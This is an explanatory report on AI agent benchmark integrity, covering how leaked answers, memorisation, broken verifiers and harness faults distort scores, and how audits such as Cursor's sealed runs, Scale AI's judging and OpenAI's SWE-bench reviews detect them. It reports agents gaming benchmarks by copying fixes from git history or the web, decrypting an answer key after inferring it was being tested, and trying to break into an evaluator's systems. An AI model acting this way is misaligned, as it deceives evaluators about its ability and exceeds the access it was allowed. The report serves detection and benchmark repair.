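| What the evaluator closes | What an honest agent loses | Where the answer may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Repository history | Clues about when and why the code changed | The web, newer package versions, the model's memory |
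| One website | Documentation on that site | Copies on other sites, the model's memory |
| The whole network | Package installation, documentation | Files left in the environment, the model's memory |
| Web pages newer than the benchmark | Recent pages that help legitimately | Pages with missing or wrong dates, the model's memory |

A fall can therefore mean that the agent had been copying, that it lost a tool it needed, or both. Running the same pair on tasks with no public answer helps separate these. Suppose the agent loses 10 points on public tasks and 3 on private ones. It had nothing to copy on the private tasks, so the 3 points probably come from losing the tools, and copying accounts for about 7 of the 10 points lost on public tasks. This assumes that the two sets of tasks need the internet equally.

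### Cursor's open and sealed runs

In 2026, Cursor published a large paired test of coding agents, described in Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. The company first had a model audit 731 SWE-bench Pro trajectories from Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, Max. The auditor saw each task and trajectory but not the result, so a pass couldn't sway its judgement.

In 57% of the trajectories, the agent found the accepted fix or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the repository's later history, which Cursor's older containers still included. In 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the fix.

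Cursor then reran the benchmark with the history removed and the network blocked, except for an approved list of package registries. Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The falls on SWE-bench Multilingual were smaller but still changed the ranking:

| Model and effort setting | Open | Sealed | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
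| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

Cursor tested 18 combinations of model and effort setting on this benchmark. Composer 2.5 ranked ninth in the open runs and last in the sealed ones.

Opus 4.6 is a partial control. It lost less than a point on both benchmarks, so the sealed environment can't have broken many tasks by itself. Newer agents may depend more on online documentation, in which case some of their drop would come from losing that documentation rather than from losing access to the answers.

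Cursor has a commercial interest in these results, since it sells Composer 2.5 in competition with the other models, and Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench. But Composer's score fell the most on SWE-bench Pro, and Jain writes that Cursor doesn't treat the model's open score there as reliable. Cursor has little reason to invent a result that makes its own model look worse. The size of the falls depends on the prompt, since agents tried to cheat more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

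SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks, so a score of 87.1% means about 637 passes. The agent retrieved the fix in 63% of those, or about 400, but sealing the environment lowered its score by only 14 points, or about 100 passes. It could apparently have solved most of those 400 tasks without looking up the answer. The 14-point fall is therefore a better guide than the 63% to how much the open score exaggerates the agent's ability. The 63% shows how often the agent used a retrieved fix instead of its own work when an answer was available.

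One agent was given a 2019 bug to fix in jq, a command-line program for processing data, but its container had a copy of jq built after the developers fixed the bug. The agent couldn't reproduce the bug, concluded that someone had already solved it, and searched for the solution. Builders can catch this mistake in the environment without running an agent by checking that the bug occurs in the container.

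### Scale AI's audit of 3,810 passes

A paired test requires a second run of every task. Scale AI, the company behind SWE-bench Pro, instead audited passing runs it already had. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,810 of these runs from five benchmarks.

A text scan first flagged signs such as access to repository history, outside websites or files used for grading. When an agent had read a past commit, the scan also compared what the agent saw with what it submitted. A model then judged every passing run, flagged or not, and a second judge challenged the verdict. If the two disagreed, another model decided. Resolving these disagreements changed 7.9% of the verdicts.

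The judges treated a pass as legitimate unless they found evidence against it, in which case they labelled it "unearned". They called an unearned pass a violation only if the agent had knowingly used a trick that affected, or was meant to affect, the grade. In one violation, the user had revealed the first six characters of the correct answer, a long code computed from other data, and the agent made up an input whose code began with those characters. In an unearned pass that was not a violation, the agent wrote all seven requested tests but put them in a new file instead of the required one.

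Two of the researchers independently labelled 39 runs to check the judges. They agreed on whether the pass was legitimate in 34 cases (87%), but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This implies that they would have agreed about 83% of the time by chance. When nearly all runs belong in one category, two people will usually agree even if they are guessing.

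When the researchers also had to separate violations from other unearned passes, they agreed on 31 runs, and the judges matched them on all 31. That comparison leaves out the eight runs on which the researchers disagreed, which were presumably the hardest. One researcher was stricter in every disagreement, so the reported rates depend partly on how strict the judges are.

The rates on SWE-bench Pro rose sharply and then fell:

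| Model | Tasks passed and compared | Tasks with a violation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 0% |

Luo and colleagues count a task if any passing attempt included a violation. Opus 4.7 had three attempts per task and Fable 5 had only one, so Opus 4.7 had more chances to commit a violation. The real increase from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 may therefore be larger than the table shows.

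The fall in the cheating rate is harder to interpret because the rate counts only passed tasks. If a model stops cheating on a task and then fails it, that task is no longer counted. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of the compared tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those 13. But on the 36 tasks that both models passed, Fable 5's cheating rate was still 67%, so this effect explains only about 7 points of the fall.

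A change in the environment could explain more of it. Scale AI did not keep network access or repository history the same for all models, so the newest ones may have had access to fewer answers. For this reason, Luo and colleagues decline to attribute it to better alignment. Running the old and new models both with and without network access and repository history would help settle the question.

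Fable 5.1 passed 51% of the 70 tasks and Fable 5 passed 74% of the same tasks, so the pass rate alone would have made Fable 5.1 look like a step backwards. The high violation rates also reflect SWE-bench Pro as much as the models, because no model exceeded 13% on any of the other four benchmarks.

### Closing one route to the answer

Luo and colleagues also repaired three tasks. Builders often test a repair by replaying the recorded exploit to confirm that it fails, then checking that the reference solution still passes. Both checks can succeed even if the answer is still available elsewhere.

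That happened on one SWE-bench Pro task. The repair removed the fix from the repository's history, and the recorded Git command no longer worked. But the container also held a readable copy of the hidden test, and one of seven agent attempts on the repaired task found it. The researchers deleted the copy and ran two models again. Neither reached the protected material, and one attempt passed without cheating.

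A few clean runs are weak evidence that no other copy remains. If each attempt has a one-in-seven chance of finding a leak, eight attempts will all miss it 29% of the time. Twenty attempts give a 95% chance of finding it at least once. Luo and colleagues therefore limit their claim to the agents and number of attempts they tested.

A sensible-looking repair can also change something that the harness never uses. In another SWE-bench Pro task, the configuration file listed the identifier of the commit with the fix. Deleting the identifier would have had no effect, because the harness ignored that field and the commit was still in the container. The researchers had to replace the container.

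The third task came from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. Agents had to build a software description of an industrial robot from its 3D parts. Three models had each downloaded an existing description from a different repository. Blocking one address would have left the others available, so the researchers cut off network access. Each model then got three new attempts, and only Fable 5 passed, once. That pass shows that an agent can still complete the task honestly.

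Scores from Cursor's sealed environment could still include some copied fixes, because package registries often hold newer versions of the library that an agent is repairing. In CAISI's tests, o3 had already used that route. Jain calls the network restriction a best-effort control.

### Answers found by searching the web

Cutting off a research agent's network access would stop it from searching the web, which is the skill the evaluator wants to measure. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) instead blocked only Hugging Face, a site where people share datasets. They tested three Perplexity search agents on questions from Humanity's Last Exam (difficult, expert-level), SimpleQA (short, factual) and GPQA (graduate-level science).

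The agents retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1% in SimpleQA and 2% to 4% in GPQA. One agent replaced its own answer with the one it had found. After Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%.

CAISI cites this as a 15% fall in performance, without mentioning that it applies only to the affected questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, about 84 of the 2,500 questions were affected. Even a fall of 15 percentage points on those would lower the total score by only half a point.

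On GPQA, one agent's accuracy on the questions where it had found a copy fell when it reran them without access to Hugging Face. Comparing those questions with the rest had not shown this effect, since the agents did no better on questions where they found a copy. Those questions may have been harder to begin with.

Hugging Face was probably not the only source of answers. When Han and colleagues limited searches to pages published before each benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell. Later pages had evidently been raising the scores, perhaps because some discussed or copied the questions. The filter relies on recorded publication dates, so it could have missed undated copies.

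An agent with a shell can download answers even if its search tool is blocked. CAISI saw this on Cybench, which uses challenges from past hacking competitions. Competitors often publish their solutions, and GPT-5 used `curl` to download one and extract the secret string it had to submit. CAISI found three such successes by GPT-5 and one by o3.

### A suspicious address is weak evidence

Han and colleagues identified copies by their web addresses. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much one can infer from such an address. They ran Tongyi Deep Research, an open research agent from Alibaba, on six medical benchmarks. They separated cases where a suspicious address only appeared in the search results from cases where the agent opened a page containing both the question and its answer.

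On MedQA, which uses questions from medical licensing exams, the agent scored 88% when a suspicious address appeared and 93% when none did. It also scored lower with a suspicious address on one other benchmark, but higher on the remaining four. By contrast, opening a page with the answer usually led to a correct response. On MedQA, the agent had the right answer 8% of the time just before opening such a page and 90% just after. The 8% figure is probably too low, since the researchers counted having no answer yet as wrong.

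Finding the answer often made little difference to the score, much as in Cursor's study. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without it. The model already knew most of the answers, so search could raise its score by at most three percentage points.

How often an agent finds leaked answers also depends on where it searches. Valyu, another commercial research agent, found none on the same 100 questions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that it relies on curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers. On PubMedQA, a benchmark built from those papers, Valyu found the answer for 78% of questions. A low rate on one benchmark therefore doesn't show that an agent's search tool is safe to use on another.

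### Anthropic's BrowseComp investigation

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that an agent should be able to answer only by searching the web. According to an entry in the OECD's AI incident database, *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), the model inferred it was being tested while working on BrowseComp, identified the benchmark and decrypted the answer key. Han and colleagues had warned seven months earlier that more capable agents might get past encryption. A filter that looks for the question and answer in plain text would miss an encrypted key.

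Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes two corrections. In the version with several agents working together, an improved check flagged 11 answers that the agents had reached by unintended means. Anthropic blocked the leaked sources and reran those questions, and the agents still answered eight correctly. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 answers wrong would have lowered it to 85.94%.

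For the single-agent version, Anthropic did mark the three newly flagged answers wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Rerunning a question measures whether the agent can find the answer properly, while marking it wrong penalises the lookup. Either method is defensible, but the two corrected scores follow different rules.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked a list of sites in both the search and page-fetching tools, had another Claude model read every transcript, and manually reviewed the transcripts that model flagged. A later version of this check found three cases that the original had missed.

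### Answers the model already remembers

Blocking network access doesn't remove what a model learned in training. On a question-and-answer benchmark, evaluators can check how many questions a model answers from memory by taking away all its tools. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that nine models answered between 11% and 44.5% of BrowseComp questions in this test. On LiveBrowseComp, a newer set, every model scored below 2%.

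The newer questions also changed the ranking of agents that could search. GLM 5.1 led the open-source models on BrowseComp but ranked in the middle on LiveBrowseComp, while DeepSeek v3.2 went from the bottom to the top.

An agent can't repair software without seeing the code, so coding benchmarks need an indirect test. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) asked ten models which file needed to change, giving them only the project's name and the text of a bug report, with no list of files.

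| Source of the bug reports | Correct file |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60–76% |
| Other tasks from the original SWE-bench | 57–71% |
| Mostly newer reports from the same projects | 50–68% |
| Other popular Python projects | At most 53% |

These results could come from memorised answers or from general familiarity with the projects. A programmer who has worked on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, can often guess which file contains a bug. The models did nearly as well on newer bug reports from the same projects, so general familiarity probably accounts for much of their success. However, the newer reports and their fixes could also have been in some models' training data, so this comparison can't rule out memorisation.

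A follow-up in December 2025 found larger gaps. Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, tested two Claude models on SWE-bench Verified and on bug reports from two other collections, SWE-rebench and BeetleBox. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were:

| What the model saw | What it had to name | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench (January 2025) | BeetleBox |
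|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | Every changed file | 65% | 17% | 12% |
| Bug report only | At least one changed file | 73% | 35% | 43% |
| Bug report and file list | Every changed file | 76% | 43% | 21% |
| Bug report and file list | At least one changed file | 84% | 87% | 69% |

Prathifkumar and colleagues emphasise the gap in the top row, but naming every file is harder when a fix changes several files. If the other collections have more such fixes, their scores would be lower even without any difference in memory.

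In the bottom row, where the model had a list of files, it did slightly better on SWE-rebench than on SWE-bench Verified. Without the list, it mainly lacked knowledge of the projects' file names. This suggests the model may have known SWE-bench's projects better, but it could also have memorised the fixes. Testing it on new reports from those projects could have helped distinguish the two explanations, but the study included none.

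In a stronger test, Liang and colleagues deleted every function that the real fix had changed and asked models to write it again from the bug report and the rest of the file. They measured what share of the five-token sequences in the new code also appeared in the original. The overlap reached 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified but only 18.2% on newer reports from the same projects. Familiarity with a project should help with both, so the difference suggests that models remember code from the benchmark's own tasks. It doesn't prove that they remember the fix, since a fix may change only a few lines of a function.

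In a further test, models saw the lines just before each change and had to continue the code. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. Liang and colleagues ran this test only on SWE-bench Verified, so there is no comparison to show how many of the matches were short changes that a good programmer would have guessed.

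## Which patterns show that correct work is being failed?

A verifier that rejects correct work gives the agent the same zero as a real failure. Exploits often leave traces to search for, but an agent whose correct work is rejected has done nothing unusual, so the evidence comes mostly from how other solutions and other agents score on the same task.

### Does the answer key pass?

The quickest check is to run the verifier on the reference solution, which should always pass. In *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) did this for all 113 tasks in the DeepSWE coding benchmark, days after its release. The check needed no model, took less than an hour on one rented machine, and cost under a dollar.

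On the first attempt, all 113 reference solutions failed. Kim reasoned that one shared fault was far more likely than 113 separate ones, and found that the audit machine lacked a plugin the harness needed to start its containers. With the plugin installed, all but four solutions passed, and those four failed again when Kim ran each one alone. Kim couldn't tell whether the tasks were broken, the tests were unreliable, or some outside software had changed. According to the DeepSWE v1.1 announcement (2026), the developers fixed dependencies that had changed and removed unreliable tests, and pass rates and model rankings stayed close to those of the original version.

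A reference solution that passed when the benchmark came out can fail later, because packages and websites change. Zhu and colleagues found that some checks in OSWorld looked for parts of live web pages that the sites had since altered, so agents that did the task correctly failed. They estimated that this understated performance by 28%. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found such changes in 12 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Rerunning the reference solutions was a more reliable check than having low-cost models review the tasks. The models often disagreed about which tasks had changed, but each change broke the reference solution.

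The result can also depend on the evaluator's own machines. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI uses only the 484 of the 500 tasks that it has validated on its own infrastructure.

A reference solution can pass even if the verifier rejects other correct solutions, as in the pyreverse task. Finding this fault requires solutions from other people or failed attempts by other agents.

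### Tasks that nobody passes

If every agent fails a task, the task may be very hard, broken, or both. In the comparison by Buchanan and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 2.0 had three tasks that no agent passed. After repairs, their pass rates were 53%, 23% and 7%. The task that reached 53% had mostly just been broken, while the one that reached only 7% was evidently hard as well.

A search for pass rates of exactly zero would have missed some of the worst faults. Two tasks that involve writing one file in two programming languages had pass rates of only 5%, which rose to 80% and 67% after repairs. Evaluators should therefore also read failed runs from tasks that agents rarely pass.

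The error messages are a good place to start. If ten different agents fail the pyreverse task and eight of them stop at the same import error, the tests probably require something the instructions left out, though eight agents could make the same mistake. When the same message appears across many unrelated tasks, as in Kim's first run, the harness or the machine is the more likely cause. Counting messages by task and across the whole benchmark separates the two cases fairly well.

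An unsolvable task can also provoke behaviour that matters more than the lost point. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a hacking task that a configuration mistake had made impossible. The agent kept trying, and ran code it had written on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage and leaked nothing, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems. Running the intended solution beforehand would probably have exposed the mistake.

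### When weaker agents do better

A task that strong agents fail and weak agents pass is more suspicious than one that every agent fails, because difficulty alone can't explain the pattern. Suppose six agents attempt a benchmark of 43 tasks. The table lists each agent's results on three of the tasks and how many of the other 40 it passed.

| Agent | Passes on the other 40 tasks | Task P | Task Q | Task R |
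|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| B | 31 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| C | 27 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| D | 20 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| E | 15 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| F | 11 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| **Correlation with the other 40** | | 0.85 | −0.64 | Undefined |

The agents that passed task Q averaged 17.7 on the other tasks, and those that failed it averaged 28.3. The correlation is the first average minus the second, divided by the standard deviation of the six scores (8.3) and multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of agents that passed. For Q this gives −10.7 / 8.3 × 0.5 = −0.64. The scores exclude Q itself because including it would push the correlation upwards.

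Task R has no correlation because every agent got the same result. A search for negative correlations will never flag tasks that every agent fails, so evaluators need to list those tasks separately.

Six agents are too few to say much about Q. If three of the six had passed it at random, 2 of the 20 possible sets of three would have given a correlation at least this negative. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because models from one developer tend to make the same mistakes.

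Negative correlations can have several causes. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) lists a wrong answer key and reversed scoring. Truong and colleagues found another cause in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, where a prompt in slang asked for a story about a scheming "bird", meaning a woman. Models that misunderstood the word and wrote about actual birds scored higher. On agent tasks, a strong agent might fail because it finds a valid solution that the tests don't allow for, or because it refuses a hacking task that a weaker agent attempts.

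A sound task can also have a low correlation with the total score if it tests a skill that the rest of the benchmark doesn't. *Unfair items detection in educational measurement* (2012) makes this point about school exams, where many manuals advise discarding any question with a negative correlation. It also describes a question that was unfair because teachers had barely covered the topic, but that still had a respectable correlation of 0.32.

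### How often the statistical flag is right

Truong and colleagues measured how often such flags are correct on nine question-and-answer benchmarks. They used a related statistic, the average correlation between one question and each of the others, and gave human reviewers the 50 most suspicious questions from each benchmark. On the benchmark where the flags were most often correct, reviewers confirmed flaws in 42 of the 50 questions (84%).

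That figure is easier to judge against the share of invalid questions in an unfiltered sample. The researchers checked the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and found that about 30 were invalid. In nearly all of those, the scoring program failed correct answers. In one case it accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Reviewers picking from those 100 questions at random would have been right about 30% of the time, so a precision of 84% would be nearly three times as high. The commonly quoted error rate of 5% for GSM8K would wrongly suggest a sixteenfold improvement.

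None of the nine was an agent benchmark. Agent benchmarks have fewer tasks, each run costs more, and a pass may depend on the harness or on an exploit, so the precision could be quite different. Someone could now test this using Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page, which gives task-by-task results for 68 test takers on DeepSWE's 113 tasks. A first step would be to check whether the four tasks Kim flagged stand out.

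### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Best scores on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. It picked 138 of the 500 tasks because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. o3 may still have solved some of them fairly often.

Engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of them, like the pyreverse task, the tests required details that the instructions never specified. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the instructions didn't mention. One of these tasks came from a fix for three bugs in a maths function, but the instructions described only one. Agents often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining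 seven flawed tasks had assorted problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because o3 did not pass them consistently. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the full benchmark. The true share of tasks with overly strict tests is probably not much higher, because o3 consistently passed the other 362 tasks. The audit doesn't show how many of those 362 have tests that are too lenient.

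If no agent could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time. But some models did pass tasks like these, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the instructions didn't ask for. The model's reasoning shows it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django, the web framework it was repairing. Passing an unfair task is therefore evidence of contamination, much as passing a deliberately impossible task is evidence of cheating.

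OpenAI then tested directly for contamination. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, fix and tests, and 15 turns to draw out what another model had memorized. A judge model rated the answers, and for the strongest cases a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly from a snippet of the bug report. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of both the bug report and the fix from just a task's identifier. OpenAI published examples but no overall rate, so it's hard to say how much memorization raised any model's score.

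The two faults make each other worse. Tests that require a name the task never states fail a capable model that hasn't seen the fix and pass a model that has memorized it. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training. On 23 February 2026 it announced that it had stopped reporting these scores, and it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

### SWE-bench Pro's verifiers

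SWE-bench Pro has similar faults. Datacurve, the company behind the DeepSWE benchmark, compared DeepSWE's verifiers with SWE-bench Pro's on 30 random tasks from each. It ran ten model configurations three times per task and had an LLM judge decide whether each patch solved the problem. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* (2026), SWE-bench Pro's verifiers rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones, compared with 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE's. Datacurve's own summary gives 25% and 8% for SWE-bench Pro.

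Errors of this size do more than lower scores. Suppose one agent really solves 70% of the tasks and another solves 50%, with the same error rates for both.

- The first agent scores 0.70 × 76% + 0.30 × 8.5%, or about 56%.
- The second scores 0.50 × 76% + 0.50 × 8.5%, or about 42%.

The real gap of 20 points has shrunk to 13.5, so the benchmark makes the two agents look more alike than they are.

Datacurve has an interest in showing that its own benchmark is better, and 30 tasks is a small sample. The 24% rate also may not hold for the whole benchmark, because a perfect agent would then score only 76%, well below Claude Opus 4.8's 87.1% in Cursor's open runs. Copying could explain some of that gap, since a copied fix has exactly the names that the tests require, and the model's sealed score was below 76%.

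OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a larger audit of all 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them. A researcher, working from a review by AI agents, judged 200 tasks broken (27.4%), and engineers in a separate review judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

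Some of the broken tasks here have tests that are too lenient. Engineers named that as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the AI-assisted review did so in 4.1%. By contrast, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 random tasks, found that lenient tests were the most common problem. The results may differ partly because OpenAI's filter used records of failed attempts, and a task with lenient tests produces few of those.

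### Repairing Terminal-Bench 2.0

Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, model-assisted review and attempts to exploit it before release. Within months, users had filed more than 50 reports of faulty tasks. Buchanan and colleagues combined those reports with saved trajectories, model reviews and runs of the reference solutions. They revised 28 of the 89 tasks, with maintainers approving each repair, and released the result as Terminal-Bench 2.1.

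In 16 of the 28 tasks, the instructions and the tests disagreed. Twelve had broken because something outside the benchmark changed, and eight had problems with the environment, such as too little memory. Some tasks had more than one fault. The effect of a repair varied enormously:

| Task | Pass rate before | Pass rate after |
|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| caffe-cifar-10 | 5.0% | 69.2% |
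| sam-cell-seg | 0.0% | 53.3% |
| gpt2-codegolf | 15.0% | 18.3% |
| query-optimize | 50.0% | 43.3% |
| overfull-hbox | 53.3% | 36.7% |

Five tasks produced most of the change, and pass rates fell on ten of the 28. On overfull-hbox, the verifier had been accepting wrong work because a faulty build had left it without the correct answer to compare against. Auditing only for false failures would have made the benchmark easier without making it more accurate.

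When instructions and tests don't match, the maintainers can change either one. Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, published an earlier repair of the same benchmark that added the missing requirement to the instructions. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution, because stating what the tests check can give away part of the answer.

The largest score gain among the 19 agents was 12 points, and the pass rates for the 28 tasks imply an average gain of about 4 points. The two weakest agents scored lower than before, which is consistent with 19 of the repaired tasks being hard ones they would rarely solve.

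The ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958 between the old and new leaderboards, where 1 would mean the same order. The old leaderboard is therefore more reliable for comparing a strong agent with a weak one than for comparing close rivals, since Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 moved up three places. Even when the ranking is stable, a claim about the score itself, such as whether an agent has passed a threshold, can still be wrong.

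### Limits on time and memory

Correct work can also fail because the agent runs out of time or memory. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, more than half of all failed runs ended at the time limit. The share ranged from 18% in Google's Gemini CLI harness to 68% in Claude Code. The verifier still grades whatever the agent has left behind at the limit, and 11.8% of the runs that hit the limit passed.

Buchanan and colleagues raised the time limit to as much as 32 times the original. Under the original limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in Terminus 2. The longer limit removed most of that gap, and for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini it cut the gap from 30 points to 5. The harnesses differed mainly in speed rather than ability.

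Whether these timeouts count as false failures depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. If speed matters, a slow agent should fail. But a limit that the reference solution can barely meet is a fault in the task. For the tasks with resource problems, Buchanan and colleagues raised limits to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and verifier needed.

Faulty environments can also lower scores. Z.ai reported that repairing only the environments, and not the instructions, raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. One repair installed a system package whose absence had crashed the Claude Code harness. The 5.5-point gain is plausible but not much larger than chance variation. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified and found that the score from a single run per task could differ by 2.2 to 6.0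 points depending on which run they picked. The 20- and 30-point gaps between harnesses are far too large for chance to explain.

Crashes matter even more if evaluators count them as failures. Buchanan and colleagues excluded runs that ended in infrastructure errors, about 27% of the total, from their analysis of why agents fail. If an agent passes 60% of its completed runs but 27% of all its runs crash, counting the crashes as failures would cut its score to about 44%.

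The benchmark's maintainers later changed how they set limits for Terminal-Bench 4.0. They ran the tasks with far more time and memory than needed, then chose limits generous enough not to affect the scores. Every task now allows eight hours, and leading models rarely run out of time, though Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes hit the limits on time and output length. It used 21.6 billion tokens, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The maintainers also fixed 19 more tasks and removed eight.

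## Which published results were corrected or withdrawn, and what caught the fault?

When a published score is faulty, someone outside the team that produced it often finds the fault. Users caught Sakana AI's inflated speed-ups by running the released code. In several later cases, outsiders found the faults by reading the trajectories.

### IQuest-Coder and the old containers

IQuest-Coder-V1 is a family of open coding models released at the start of January 2026. Its developers announced a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified and published the trajectories behind it. Within days, users on X found runs in which the agent had used `git log` to look up the fix in the repository's later history. The developers had used old containers that still held the later commits, four months after Jacob Kahn reported the problem on SWE-bench's GitHub page. *IQuest-Coder-V1*, a technical review of the models,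 reports that the developers reran the test in the official environment and lowered the score to 76.2%.

Accounts of the case put the share of runs with such a lookup at 24.4%, but differ on whether this is a share of all runs or only of those that passed. Assuming one run per task, it is probably all runs. The benchmark has 500 tasks, and 24.4% of 500 is exactly 122. A score of 81.4% means 407 passes, and no whole number out of 407 rounds to 24.4% (99 gives 24.3% and 100 gives 24.6%).

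The corrected score means 381 passes, only 26 fewer than before, although agents had looked at the history in 122 runs. Apparently, most of those agents either could have passed without the answer or never used what they saw, much as in Cursor's sealed runs. The figure of 26 is rough, because the 5.2-point correction is within the range that Bjarnason and colleagues found chance alone can produce.

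Even so, the correction from 81.4% to 76.2% changed how IQuest-Coder compared with its rivals. The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists five proprietary models in its results table, the best of which is Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.9%. The original score would have beaten all five. The corrected score ties with Gemini 3 Pro and trails the other four, but it is still the highest among the open models in the table.

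In the same table, Yang and colleagues also list identical scores for two IQuest-Coder models on three benchmarks: 76.2 on SWE-bench Verified, 62.5 on Mind2Web and 73.9 on a test of tool use. Both models are "Loop" variants, which pass text through the same layers twice, but only one is trained to reason at length before answering. On the first version of Terminal-Bench, they score 30.0 and 51.3. The corresponding models without the loop differ on all of these benchmarks, by nearly 17 points on Mind2Web. Three exact matches are very unlikely to occur by chance, and a copying error in the table seems the most likely explanation. Checking for repeated scores doesn't require access to any trajectories.

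The developers could also have caught the original fault by reading a small random sample of runs. If 24.4% of runs contain a lookup, a sample of ten has a 94% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.756¹⁰). The reader would still have to notice that the commits were later than the task's starting point.

### Three submissions to Terminal-Bench

Companies submit results to the Terminal-Bench leaderboard using their own harnesses, often built around another company's model. A harness can therefore give the model an answer even if the model doesn't look for one. Problems with three submissions led the maintainers to change the rules for version 2.0. Newer versions have since replaced it, and Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) refers to Terminal-Bench 4.0, but the same faults could occur on any leaderboard that accepts outside submissions.

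Pilot, QuantFlow's agent, opened test files in 415 of its 429 runs (97%), though it shouldn't have had those files while it was working. According to Terminal-Bench, Pilot's setup step uploaded each task's `tests/` folder. QuantFlow said the upload was accidental and was left over from adapting the code it used for its own automated testing. The maintainers removed the submission and invited the company to resubmit.

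The explanation is plausible, because a developer who tests an agent in-house has to keep the tests somewhere. But who put the tests there, and why, makes no difference to the score, since an agent that can read them knows what they check.

OpenBlock's agent, OB-1, broke the rules twice. Its original submission to Terminal-Bench 1.0 changed the time limits. OpenBlock said it hadn't known this was cheating and resubmitted soon afterwards. The maintainers also report that OB-1 stored encrypted solutions in its program file. They removed OB-1 from the leaderboard, and OpenBlock apologised publicly.

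Encrypting the answers also hides them from a text search of the program. A reviewer might still notice signs of stored answers, such as a correct solution that appears before the agent has examined the problem. Changing the task slightly could help too, because a stored answer would no longer fit.

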